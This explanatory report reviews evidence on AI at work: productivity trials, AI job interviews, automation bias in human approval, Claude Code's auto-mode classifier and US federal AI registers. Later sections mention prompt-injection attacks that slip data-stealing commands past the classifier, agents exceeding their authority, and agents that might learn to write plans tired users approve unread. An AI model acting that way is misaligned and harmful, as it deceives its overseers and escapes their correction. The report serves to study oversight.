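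METR considers these figures unreliable because developers' reluctance to work without AI affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers pickier.

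A trial can miss most of the effect if developers leave out the tasks that AI would speed up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six and 80% on the other four. The average saving is 38%, but if she submits only the six, the measured saving will be 10%. METR therefore thinks the real speedup was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this in the tasks developers did submit. The saving was 6% overall, but 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

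Agents created a further problem, because people who work on something else while an agent runs can't easily say how long its task took. One alternative is to estimate the time from records. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff and estimated that the tasks would have taken an engineer between about 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain and believes the true gain is substantially lower. People give agents some jobs they would never have bothered to do by hand, so a job that would have taken ten hours isn't necessarily worth ten hours of work.

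The refusals are relevant to the gradual-failure stories, which require dependence on AI, among other things. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. But that comparison describes reluctance, and most participants could evidently still work by hand when METR paid them to.

### Better service without better solutions

When workers had the assistant, Alibaba's customers rated their chats 0.04 points higher on average on a five-point scale, and the share of ratings of one or two fell by 1.2 percentage points. But customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of all chats. Ni and colleagues point out that company rules, which hadn't changed, determined which remedies a worker could offer. Workers with the assistant could explain a refused refund more quickly and politely,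 but they still couldn't give the customer the money.

The evidence on code quality is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved about 10% more of the pull requests they examined after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, the success rate for compiling code fell by 17%, perhaps because developers accepted suggestions and compiled them to see whether they worked.

The consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble tested AI on a more open-ended job. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), professionals there spent a day developing products for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. The trial ran in the summer before the first working paper came out, according to a co-author's account on One Useful Thing, also titled *The Cybernetic Teammate*. In the version published in 2026,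 which covers 791 professionals, individuals with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it.

AI mainly improved the ideas people started with and didn't make people much better at choosing among them. People therefore still used their own judgment to choose, but AI had already influenced which ideas they could choose from.

### Novices and experts

Many trials found that AI helped weaker or newer workers most. Alibaba's assistant raised the ratings of the lowest-rated fifth of workers by an estimated 0.81 points and lowered those of the highest-rated fifth by 0.28. The top workers spent more time in other chats, replied more slowly, and had more customers come back within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well.

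These numbers may exaggerate how much the gap narrowed, because people picked out for a good or bad month tend to move back toward the average the next month anyway. The bottom fifth's average rating rose by 0.80 points among workers with the assistant. An effect of 0.81 would mean that similar workers without it didn't improve at all, which would be surprising. The top group's repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points over three days, a small but real harm. That rise is harder to explain as a return to the average, because Ni and colleagues formed the groups from ratings.

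The best-known evidence on novices comes from a study that wasn't randomized. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support workers whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. According to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, novices and less skilled workers gained roughly 30–34%, and the most experienced gained little. Comparing workers who got the tool early with those still waiting for it is much better than comparing enthusiasts with skeptics, but the comparison can mislead if managers start with the teams they expect to improve.

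The Alibaba trial and the earlier study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar effects on novices but different effects on customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found more output per hour and little change in customer satisfaction, whereas Alibaba's customers were more satisfied but their problems were no more likely to stay solved. The earlier study covered long technical support conversations, where a good diagnosis may help more in solving the problem than it does in a dispute over shipping fees.

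In a field experiment with entrepreneurs in Kenya, AI advice widened the skill gap instead of narrowing it. Cruces and colleagues report that the advice did not significantly change average revenue or profit, but it helped businesses that had been doing well and hurt those that had been doing badly. One possible reason is that an AI assistant for customer service suggests a reply that is usually suitable, while an entrepreneur gets many suggestions and has to judge which ones fit her business. If so, AI could narrow skill gaps in routine work and widen them in work that involves consequential decisions.

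If novices with AI perform almost as well as experts, a company has less reason to keep experts, including those who could tell when the AI is wrong. It therefore matters whether novices still learn the job. Cruces and colleagues tested this outside the workplace by asking 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution. AI closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between people with more and less education. When the participants then answered questions without AI, those who had used it did no worse than the others.

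But the follow-up came immediately after a single task, so it indicates little about the effects of years of reliance. The results may also be different for programming. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents made people more productive but harmed their understanding.

### Which work moved

AI could also change how people divide work among themselves. The best test is a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot in email, documents and video meetings. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half got access for six months, and they spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of almost 12. For regular users, who opened Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours.

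The larger figure is probably too high. Someone who used Copilot in 40% of the weeks does not count as a regular user but may still have saved time, and the formula attributes any time saved this way to the regular users.

Time spent in meetings didn't change, although people used Copilot most in meetings, and workers didn't become the main author of more documents. Dillon and colleagues conclude that people changed what they could change alone. Workers can read email faster on their own, but they need everyone's agreement to shorten a weekly meeting. Most of their colleagues didn't have Copilot, so the trial can't show what happens when a whole company reorganizes around AI. Use also depended heavily on the employer, ranging from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. This fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues that organizations change more slowly than the technology does.

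Microsoft sells Copilot and employs several of the researchers, but the finding that responsibilities stayed the same is hardly an advertisement for it.

The other trials found smaller shifts. At Procter & Gamble, without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, both groups produced more balanced proposals, so a company might need fewer meetings between departments, or fewer people. At Alibaba, when workers had the assistant, customers uploaded fewer pictures, wrote shorter messages and more often just confirmed what the worker had said. This saved customers effort, but it also made the diagnosis rely more on the AI's first guess.

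### AI interviewers and human recruiters

The trial closest to a consequential decision concerned hiring. In Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in all three groups, based on the interview and a standardized test. The jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

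Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by humans, contrary to what professional recruiters had forecast. For example, if recruiters would otherwise have made offers to 10 of every 100 applicants, they made them to about 11.2. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, reports that the direct comparison between AI and human interviewers covers 53,660 applications.

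The later results suggest that the increase in offers wasn't simply due to recruiters becoming less strict. Across all applicants, 18% more started a job and 17% more were still in it after 30 days, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). The two increases are almost equal, so people hired after an AI interview stayed about as often as those hired after a human one. However, a month is a short period, and retention doesn't measure how well people did the job.

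The AI could not hire anyone, but replacing the interviewer still changed who got a job, because recruiters could judge applicants only on the information from the interview. The 12% is a net figure, so it may understate how many decisions changed. In the invented case of 100 applicants, the AI interview might have led to offers for 3 people who would otherwise have been rejected and rejections for 1.8 who would otherwise have received offers. Total offers would then rise by 1.2, even though 4.8 outcomes had changed.

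If AI interviews gave recruiters better evidence, this influence may have helped them make the decisions they wanted to make rather than reduced their control. Recruiters also seem to have taken the task seriously, since they needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as those led by people, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. That extra time reduces the firm's savings and gives the firm a reason to have AI do the evaluation next.

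### Measuring help instead of authority

In all these trials, people made the final choice.

| Trial | What the AI did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Ni and colleagues) | Suggested a diagnosis and a solution | Whether to send, edit or ignore the suggestion, within company rules on remedies |
| Three companies (Cui and colleagues) | Suggested code as developers typed | Which suggestions to accept, and whether the code passed review |
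| Open-source projects (Becker and colleagues; METR) | Wrote and edited code on request | Which tasks to do, whether to use AI, and when the work was good enough |
| 66 firms (Dillon and colleagues) | Summarized and drafted emails, documents and meeting notes | Whether to use the tool at all, and what to do with its output |
| Procter & Gamble (Dell'Acqua and colleagues) | Helped to develop product ideas | Which idea to propose |
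| Recruitment firm (Jabarian and Henkel) | Interviewed applicants | Whom to hire |

On the scale from the loan example, the AI in these trials informed or recommended. Only the voice agent did something significant without approval for each case, which was to collect evidence. The trials therefore measure how much AI helps people, not how much authority people give it.

Productivity and an AI's authority over decisions can change independently. Suppose a loan officer studies all 20 files she handles each day. Her bank then starts giving her an AI recommendation for each file, and she still handles 20 a day but studies only two. A productivity trial would find no effect, although the AI now has real authority over 90% of her decisions. At another bank, an AI assistant that fills in forms could double an officer's output without influencing any decisions.

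Alibaba's data contain slight evidence of such a transfer. Workers sent the AI's suggestions unchanged about three times as often as they edited them. They used suggestions almost as often when the AI's category for the problem differed from the one they later recorded as when the two matched. For the lowest-rated fifth of workers, the rates were 37% when the categories differed and 40% when they matched. For the highest-rated fifth, they were 16% and 20%. The gaps should have been wider if workers had checked every suggestion closely. But a suggestion could be good even when the categories differed, and the stakes in any one chat were low.

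Most of the trials are also dated. The first of Cui's began before the release of ChatGPT, and the Alibaba paper from November 2026 describes an experiment from early 2024. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) reported that every study in the literature on AI and productivity had examined tools for text completion or chat, not agents. That is slightly too broad, because Cursor already included an agent when Becker and colleagues ran their trial, and some developers in METR's second trial, which METR considers unreliable, used several agents at once.

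Evidence on agents from 2026 is still thin. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days on which developers at a company tried an agent in their own field. Their solutions lagged behind those written without AI. By the second day, the gap had narrowed in code quality and readability but mostly remained in how well the code worked. The developers' inexperience with agents was a major factor, and the researchers reconfigured the agent between the two days, so the first results from a newly introduced agent may predict later ones poorly.

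Randomized trials are also becoming harder to run as AI spreads. Microsoft's trial of Copilot ended early because developers in the comparison group wanted to use it, and participants in METR's trial avoided tasks they might have to do without AI. Researchers may soon find it easier to recruit people who will hand a task over to AI completely than people who will work without it.

### A trial that would measure the transfer

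An experiment to measure an AI's authority would have to randomize what the AI recommends or may do, not only who has access to it. Experiments on how people review AI advice do some of this, but this section is about real decisions inside an organization. A bank that lends to small businesses could run such a trial in three parts.

In the first part, the AI would write a recommendation for every application, and the bank would show it to the loan officer in a random half of the cases. Suppose officers reach the same answer as the AI in 80% of the cases where they can't see its recommendation and in 95% of the cases where they can. The recommendation then changed the outcome in about 15% of cases:

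0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15

*Better Together* (2025) used a similar design in recruitment. For four real job openings, 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview. The researchers kept the applicants the same and varied whether recruiters saw the AI's report on them.

This comparison would miss officers who stopped thinking but would have agreed with the AI anyway. To find them, the bank could take 800 borderline applications for which its senior staff consider either answer defensible. The AI would write an honest case for approval and an honest case for refusal, and a coin flip would determine which one the officer saw as the recommendation. If officers approved 70% of the 400 files with a case for approval and 30% of the 400 with a case for refusal, the recommendation would have settled 40% of them:

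0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4

The logic and the main assumption are the same as for take-up. The assumption is that no officer does the opposite of what the AI recommends. The margin of error would be about six percentage points, or more if each officer handled many of the files. Officers would have to agree beforehand to work with recommendations that might vary, and every refused applicant should get a second review. The bank could also log which documents the officers opened, because an officer who never looked at the accounts can't have formed her own view of them.

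The second part would randomly assign bank branches to one of two rules for loans under $50,000. In some branches, an officer would confirm every loan. In others, an agent would grant or refuse the loans, and staff would check one in twenty. The bank should compare costs, missed payments, how long mistakes went unnoticed, and how many it could still correct. After a year, managers in both groups could set their own limits on which loans the agent decides. If managers who had worked with the agent let it decide larger loans while the others kept confirming each case, delegation would have led to more delegation, as in the gradual-failure stories.

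In the last part, the bank would switch the AI off for a month in randomly chosen branches, with extra staff on call to protect applicants. Branches that had never used the AI would provide a baseline for how many loans a normal team can process and how many it gets wrong. If the branches that had relied on the AI for a year did much worse than that and hadn't recovered by the end of the month, the bank would know that it could no longer easily take the work back.

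## Whether human approval keeps the decision with people

In most deployments of language models, a person approves the output before it takes effect. In hiring, for example, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The approver has formal authority over the decision, but has real authority only if they would notice and stop a wrong recommendation. A record of approvals doesn't show whether they would.

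### What an approval rate can hide

Suppose a bank's AI makes 1,000 loan recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. Two loan officers each review the full set, approve 930 and reject 70. The first studies the files, and her rejections include 45 of the wrong recommendations. The second rejects files at random. Since 5% of the recommendations are wrong, he can expect to catch three or four of them:

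70 × 0.05 = 3.5

| | Officer who studies the files | Officer who rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 45 | 3 or 4 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 25 | 66 or 67 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 5 | 46 or 47 |
| **Share of errors caught** | **90%** | **7%** |

The officers overrule the AI equally often, so only the share of errors they catch tells them apart.

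A high approval rate doesn't prove that officers are careless. If a model made 10 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, an officer who caught them all and rejected nothing else would approve 99%. An approval rate may rise because the model has improved or because officers have stopped reading the recommendations.

Frequent rejections don't necessarily show that people are catching bad advice either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a biased one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, and they followed the biased AI as often as the fair one. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias, so its designers had some influence over the outcome even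 though people made every decision.

An organization needs cases where it already knows the right answer to measure how many errors a reviewer catches. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors in an AI's output. A bank, for example, could add invented loan files in which the AI has misread the applicant's income. The planted errors would have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, and employers might misuse the results to rate their staff.

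A diligent reviewer can still have a low catch rate, because a file that leaves out one of the bakery's bank accounts would mislead even an officer who read every page.

### Why people approve wrong recommendations

People tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong (automation bias). They are also more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own (anchoring). After many requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve (approval fatigue). Time pressure makes careful review harder, because checking a recommendation takes longer than accepting it.

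Wilson and colleagues tested how much an AI's bias carries over into people's choices. In their experiment, 528 participants screened résumés for 16 occupations, completing 1,526 scenarios. For each scenario, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control which racial group it favored and how strongly.

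Without AI recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, participants favored that group too, up to 90% of the time. They followed the AI whether its bias matched common stereotypes or contradicted them, so their existing preferences alone don't explain their choices. Experience in hiring made no clear difference.

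The main candidates had similar qualifications, so a participant who followed the AI in one scenario wasn't choosing a worse candidate. The discrimination was in the pattern across many choices, which is hard for someone who sees only a few to notice. Wilson told HR Dive that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless those biases were obvious. Participants had at most 48 seconds per résumé, but the researchers didn't vary the time limit, so the experiment can't show how much haste contributed.

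Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype.

A better AI can also make people less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better. This fits Athey, Bryan and Gans's prediction that a good AI gives people less reason to pay attention.

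### The power to write the shortlist

A recruiter who reviews only an AI's shortlist can reject weak candidates, but she can't restore strong ones the AI left off. Suppose the AI shortlists 150 of 1,000 applicants and wrongly drops 30 good ones. Even if she catches every mistake among the 150, she never sees the 30 who were dropped.

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals between September and December 2025. Nearly all felt they controlled the hiring decisions, but many used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring criteria, to filter applicants, and to summarize interviews for the hiring manager. One recruiter said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to check the summaries against the transcripts.

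Another recruiter "almost blindly" advanced the 15% of applicants that an agent had approved. She still felt in control because the agent did only what she told it to. That argument is much weaker where the AI also wrote the screening criteria.

Surati and colleagues approached 560 people to find most of their participants, so the recruiters they interviewed may not be typical. The interviews also can't show whether the companies would have hired different people without AI. *Better Together* gives stronger evidence on this because it varied whether recruiters saw reports on AI interviews. In its two experiments, candidates shortlisted with the help of these reports passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those shortlisted from résumés. The AI evidently had a meaningful influence on the shortlist, which in this case improved the results.

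Whoever sets the default has a similar power. In the World Economic Forum article quoted earlier, Bader warns that oversight becomes ceremonial if managers must defend every departure from an AI's recommendation. A manager who can approve a recommendation with one click but must write a page to reject it will probably approve more often, even if she has full authority to refuse.

Recruiters may keep more control if they also search for candidates themselves. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software suggested candidates by matching CVs to the job advertisement. The recruiter could examine or skip this list, and then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs.

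The AI's own lists were less fair in their gender balance than those recruiters made without it. But the fairest lists came from recruiters who first examined the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates. This is encouraging evidence from real work, but it doesn't show whether recruiters caught bad recommendations. Recruiters also chose when to use the AI, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so differences between vacancies could explain some of the result.

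### Approving each step or watching the work

Agents make review harder because a single task can involve dozens of actions. In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. A user has to pursue her own goal, follow the agent's plan and judge each request for approval, while the agent produces text faster than she can read it. She starts to approve out of habit. Because she does less of the work herself, she also loses the skills and situational knowledge needed to catch a serious mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to step in as automated systems become more capable.

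Training could make the problem worse if developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success. Agents may then learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, because tired users accept them.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that people using a search engine evaluate the results it returns, while people using an agent are asked to authorize actions in the middle of a changing plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not proof that people can't adapt. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is still limited, and comes partly from users' own accounts and studies of other uses of AI, such as writing essays.

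Another reply is that approving every step is poor oversight, and that people do better to watch the work and interrupt when something goes wrong. Kaya and Bogers call a person who supervises this way a "human on the loop". Anthropic took a similar view in its study of agent autonomy, after finding that experienced users approved more sessions automatically but also interrupted more often.

People who are asked to approve fewer things can spend longer on each. A loan officer with an hour to review 200 requests has 18 seconds for each, but she has six minutes for each if she reviews only the ten most important. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject only 3% of requests to approve individual actions but 39% of the plans Claude presents. Users seem to give plans more thought, though they may reject many because they want something different,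 not because they have found an error. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it, so the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest.

However, people who stop approving each step don't necessarily watch the agent work instead. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that 17 experienced developers, interviewed in July and August 2025, rarely watched their agents work. They mostly controlled the agents by restricting them and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and by reviewing the result afterward. Some found it easier to restart an agent than to correct it midway.

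To save time, many relied on shortcuts when they reviewed the work:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well.

One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another read and approved every line. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made live monitoring less necessary. Skipping it may be riskier with the longer tasks that agents handle in late 2026. Passi also co-wrote the paper arguing that agents push people out of the loop, so the two papers are not independent.

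#### Looking for errors after the agent has finished

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in the work of an agent that can browse the web. Each study had 12 participants, all technology company employees. In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, but only three participants noticed.

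In the second study, participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. They identified 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart summarizing the process and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough.

The researchers then built a new display based on the list and compared it with the standard one. Participants judged a set of answers, half of which were wrong. With the new display, participants who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%.

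But the published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. They also rated their confidence higher when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Studies this small can't give precise estimates, but a company could easily mistake faster and more confident reviews for better oversight.

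Review also works only if an agent respects the limits placed on it, and agents sometimes exceed their authority. OpenAI had published 19 such cases by mid-October 2026, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

### Claude Code hands over the approving

Claude Code used to ask for approval before each action by default, which led to approval fatigue, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic previewed an alternative, auto mode, in March 2026 and opened it to all users in July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans.

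In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each action before Claude takes it. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own working environment. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

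On the scale from the loan example, Claude Code has moved from acting after approval to acting within limits, and nobody is required to check samples. Users can switch back at any time, and organizations can add their own rules, but Anthropic now sets most of the limits for anyone who keeps the default. Before this change, a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks turned off, so many users had stopped reviewing each action.

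#### What the testers missed

Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers who worked on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test measured. No dangerous command ran.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
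|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| **Total** | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who got through that many requests may have been quicker to approve from the start.

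Real users might be more careful than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But even at four times the testers' rate, they would catch only about 54% of dangerous commands. A more important limitation is that the experiment measured only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless, so the comparison also requires the share of harmless commands that auto mode blocks.

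Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and may have chosen auto mode for different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode, and it reports that teams and enterprises using it ship about 25% more pull requests.

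#### What the classifier still misses

The classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Auto mode may not reduce harm despite its lower miss rate, because it also lets agents work longer without stopping. At the rates in the experiment, the testers would let through 864 of every 1,000 dangerous commands and the classifier about 110. The total harm would be the same if agents in auto mode attempted about eight times as many dangerous commands of similar severity.

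Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He worries most about attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, a software package might tell the agent to run an ordinary-looking setup command that steals data. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks of this general kind succeeded against three Claude models, but Willison doubts that any classifier could stop his example. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

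Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Those reviewers would need to be much more careful than the testers were, and to have enough time and information to recognize a dangerous change.

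## Language models in government administration and public decisions

A person whose government refuses her a disability pension usually has nowhere else to apply, whereas a business that one bank refuses a loan can try another. Public agencies therefore often have to explain their decisions and allow appeals, which most companies don't have to do. These duties could make governments slower than companies to hand decisions to language models. They also produce registers and court judgments, which make some public decisions easier to study than private ones.

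### What US agencies report

US federal agencies, except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, have to list their AI uses each year for the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The list grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the latest increase as 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives it as nearly 70%, because they use different totals for 2024.

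Most of the listed uses were not in regular operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which reorganizes the official file, counts 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 uses not yet deployed and 314 retired. Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, which accounted for more than a quarter of the increase across all agencies. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to include research projects and that its actual use hadn't changed much.

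Language models account for only part of the list. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. In the 2025 list, generative AI made up 58% of the 394 uses in IT, or about 230, and a similar share in human resources. Older kinds of machine learning made up 70% of uses in science.

Federal agencies labeled 445 AI uses, or 12% of the total, as high-impact in 2025. A year earlier, they labeled 351 (16%) as affecting people's rights or safety, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445, including a tool that summarizes clinical data.

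### A label based on formal authority

A federal agency's use of AI counts as high-impact only if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with serious effects. An agency can argue that an AI that only makes recommendations does not meet this test because an official makes the decision, even if the official accepts every recommendation. The test can therefore miss uses in which the AI effectively decides. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether an AI is part of the decision-making process than whether it is a principal basis for the decision.

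Agencies also apply the test differently. PATTERN, a score for a prisoner's risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 list. The Office of Justice Programs labeled it high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

Das and colleagues matched 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 with their 2025 entries. By 2025, 44 were no longer in the highest category. The rules required no explanation for 28 of the 44, and agencies gave none for 18. The Justice Department had to justify a group of 32 entries and used the same sentence, a restatement of the definition, for all of them. One was a LexisNexis product whose output the department described identically in 2024 and 2025.

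OMB also stopped asking agencies whether an AI could act without direct human involvement, the question that came closest to measuring authority. In 2024, agencies answered "no" for more than 60% of entries. The 2025 list can't show whether that share fell as agents improved.

An AI can affect a case without deciding it. At the Social Security Administration, one model picks out disability claims likely to succeed, so that staff can approve them quickly. Two others flag claims that probably contain errors, so that staff look at them more closely. People make the final decisions. These are scoring systems of a kind that predates chatbots, but a language model that sorted written appeals by urgency could affect cases in the same way.

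#### Missing safeguards and missing answers

AI Analytics reports that only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses had an established way to appeal. This sounds worse than it is, because agencies have to answer the question only for uses they have deployed. The percentages that Das and colleagues give imply that about 227 were deployed. If all 16 were among them, the share with an appeal process would be 7%, compared with less than 4% of the full 445:

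16 ÷ 227 ≈ 0.07

Agencies also said that an appeal process was in progress for 78 uses and not applicable to 34.

Veterans Affairs accounts for many of the gaps, including 94 of the 102 deployed high-impact uses with no answer about potential harms and other impacts. The department had published much more about its safeguards in 2024, and it may still have them. But fewer than one in five deployed high-impact uses had an established training program for their operators, so many operators may not know when to distrust the output.

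Other countries' registers don't provide a comparable count. Das and colleagues cite a study of registers across 72 countries, which found that the registers rarely include questions about appeals, risks or outside evaluation.

### Chatbots for civil servants

General-purpose chatbots have spread much further than the inventory suggests. An OMB official said at a FedScoop event that in 2025, more than three-quarters of the large agencies covered by a federal financial management law gave at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. In a separate file on commercial AI, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, and 87% of agencies said they used commercial AI to summarize long reports. These tools are the most widespread federal AI but are among the least documented, because the file contains only each agency's answers about a list of common tasks and doesn't describe individual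 uses, their data or their oversight.

Britain has published several evaluations of what happened when civil servants received a chatbot. Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports on the largest trial. Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) adds a comparison with staff who didn't have the tool, and Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) examines individual tasks. The three evaluations are not independent, because both departments also took part in the largest trial.

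| Evaluation | Staff with licenses | Source of the estimate | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 at 12 organizations | Users' estimates of their daily saving | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | Survey answers from users and non-users, adjusted for job, attitudes to AI and other differences | 19 minutes a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | Users' diaries of their tasks for one week | From 1.3 hours saved on drafting a document to 0.6 hours lost on scheduling |

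The 26 minutes comes from 7,115 people who chose a range, such as "more than an hour", which the researchers then converted to a single number. If everyone who didn't answer the survey had saved nothing, the average for all 20,000 would have been about nine minutes:

26 × 7,115 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 9

That assumption is extreme, but people who like a tool may be more willing to answer a survey about it. People can even misjudge the direction of an effect when they report it themselves, as experienced software developers did when they said AI had sped them up although it had slowed them down.

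The Department for Work and Pensions used a comparison group, which makes its estimate of 19 minutes saved more credible. However, staff volunteered for licenses or were nominated by colleagues, and the researchers had no measurements from before the trial. Keen users might therefore have worked faster even without the licenses.

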